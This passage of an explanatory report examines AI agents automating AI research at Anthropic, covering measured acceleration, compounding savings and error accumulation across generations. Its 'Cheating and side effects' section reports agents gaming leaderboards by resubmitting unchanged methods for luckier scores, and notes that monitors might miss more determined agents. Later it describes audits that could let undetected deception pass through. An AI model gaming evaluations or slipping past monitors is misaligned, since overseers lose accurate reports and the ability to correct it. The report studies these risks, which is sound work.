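Agents given a human idea to start from did no better in 30 runs than agents without one did in another 30. Human research still mattered, because every run began with a survey of published work. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which built on an earlier paper. People had also chosen the failures and inspected the benchmarks by hand.

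#### Cheating and side effects

A monitor checked 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse, called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

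The methods also had side effects that the checks allowed. An automated loop can protect an ability only if its tests are precise enough to detect a loss, and these tests were too small to catch moderate ones. The evaluator rejected a method only if a general ability fell clearly below its original level, which usually required a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is stronger than these results support.

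### How much research AI does at Anthropic

Each of these studies covers a single project. In September 2026, Anthropic rated its own research and development work to estimate AI's role across the whole company. It found that Claude led 26% of this work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude at least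 collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic's own models therefore supplied both the evidence and the ratings. If they overrate Claude's role, the figure is too high, although the same bias in both months couldn't easily explain such a large rise. More fundamentally, a share of work isn't a measure of speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller because supervising Claude takes time.

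To study the pace of progress, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

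METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this reasoning. The published data are better evidence that the pace has increased than of why it has, and they don't show how much of the increase came from loops like AutoTTS rather than from everyday help with coding and experiments.

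### When savings would compound

An agent that makes language models cheaper to run could also make its own next search cheaper. The savings would pay for more searches, which might find more savings. AutoTTS shows only the first step.

The new controller saves tokens when a model samples many answers to a question and takes a vote. Nothing in the paper suggests that Claude Code works this way when it writes controllers. Most of the money spent on the search presumably went to Claude Code's own reading and writing, since replay needs no model calls. The new controller wouldn't reduce that cost, so a second search would cost about as much as the first.

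Even if agents did use such votes, the saving would be limited. Suppose voting made up 20% of an agent's costs and a new controller cut that part by 35%. Total costs would fall by 7% once, and the agent would have to discover something else to save more.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare a one-time saving with a compounding one. It shows the cost of agent work after a series of discoveries, as a percentage of the original cost.

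| Discoveries | Only the first saves money | Each saves half as much as the last | Each saves 10% of the remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% | 35% |

Progress soon stops if each discovery saves half as much as the last. For savings to keep compounding, they have to lower the cost of the agents' own work, and that cost has to be what limits research. The additional research this allows also has to keep finding improvements of similar size.

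Often it isn't. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote more code, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Experiments also need compute, however cheap it is to think of them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and experiment compute matter equally:

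rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

A 35% saving would allow about 1.54 times as much agent work (1/0.65). If agents did all the labour and experiment compute stayed the same, algorithms would improve only about 1.24 times as fast (√1.54).

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, uses the model in reverse to infer effective labour from METR's estimate. Progress comes from both better algorithms and growth in training compute. If each had contributed half, doubling the total pace without faster growth in compute would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which in the model requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, the current figure might be about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up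 of about twelve times. Such self-reports are weak support, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms and compute contributed equally.

Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect the acceleration to compound. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would also fit the published estimate. A pace that keeps rising as models improve, after accounting for growth in compute and staff, would be evidence of compounding. So far, compounding is a forecast based on a model, and no public measurement covers the whole process from a more efficient algorithm to better agents to further discoveries.

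### Errors passed from one loop to the next

When one loop starts from another's result, selection errors can accumulate along with real gains. In an extreme case, every generation would propose one change like the harmful one described earlier, which lowers true accuracy by 4 points but has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. Over 20 generations, each tested on fresh problems, the team would accept about three such changes and record a total gain of about 7 points, while true accuracy would fall by about 13.

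Real loops should do better than this, because some of their proposals help. If helpful and harmful changes are equally common and equally large, choosing by score still improves the program on average, though luck makes the measured improvement larger than the real one.

Hu and Tang measured how overstatement accumulates within single loops, and the PersonTTS experience bank may have carried some overstatement from one search to the next. But nobody seems to have measured how such errors accumulate over several generations of agents.

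The closest example is a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Petri scores also guided the search, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high. The experiment covered only one generation, since the resulting model didn't train another.

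Trying a result on new test problems, which can expose a lucky choice, doesn't reveal a fault in the test itself. If an auditing model overlooks one form of deception, every generation selected by that audit could keep it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that errors which neither people nor agents notice could leave researchers wrongly confident that the next agent is safe. Their claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and it applies most to work that people find hard to check. In the main study by Chen and colleagues, Claude models did the research, monitored it and audited the results, so an error they all tend to miss could have passed through every stage.

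A team can limit the accumulation by keeping the original program and comparing each generation with it on new problems. In the example above, a large enough comparison would reveal the 13-point loss that the recorded gains hid. People would still have to check the evaluator separately, using cases that no model in the loop helped write or grade.
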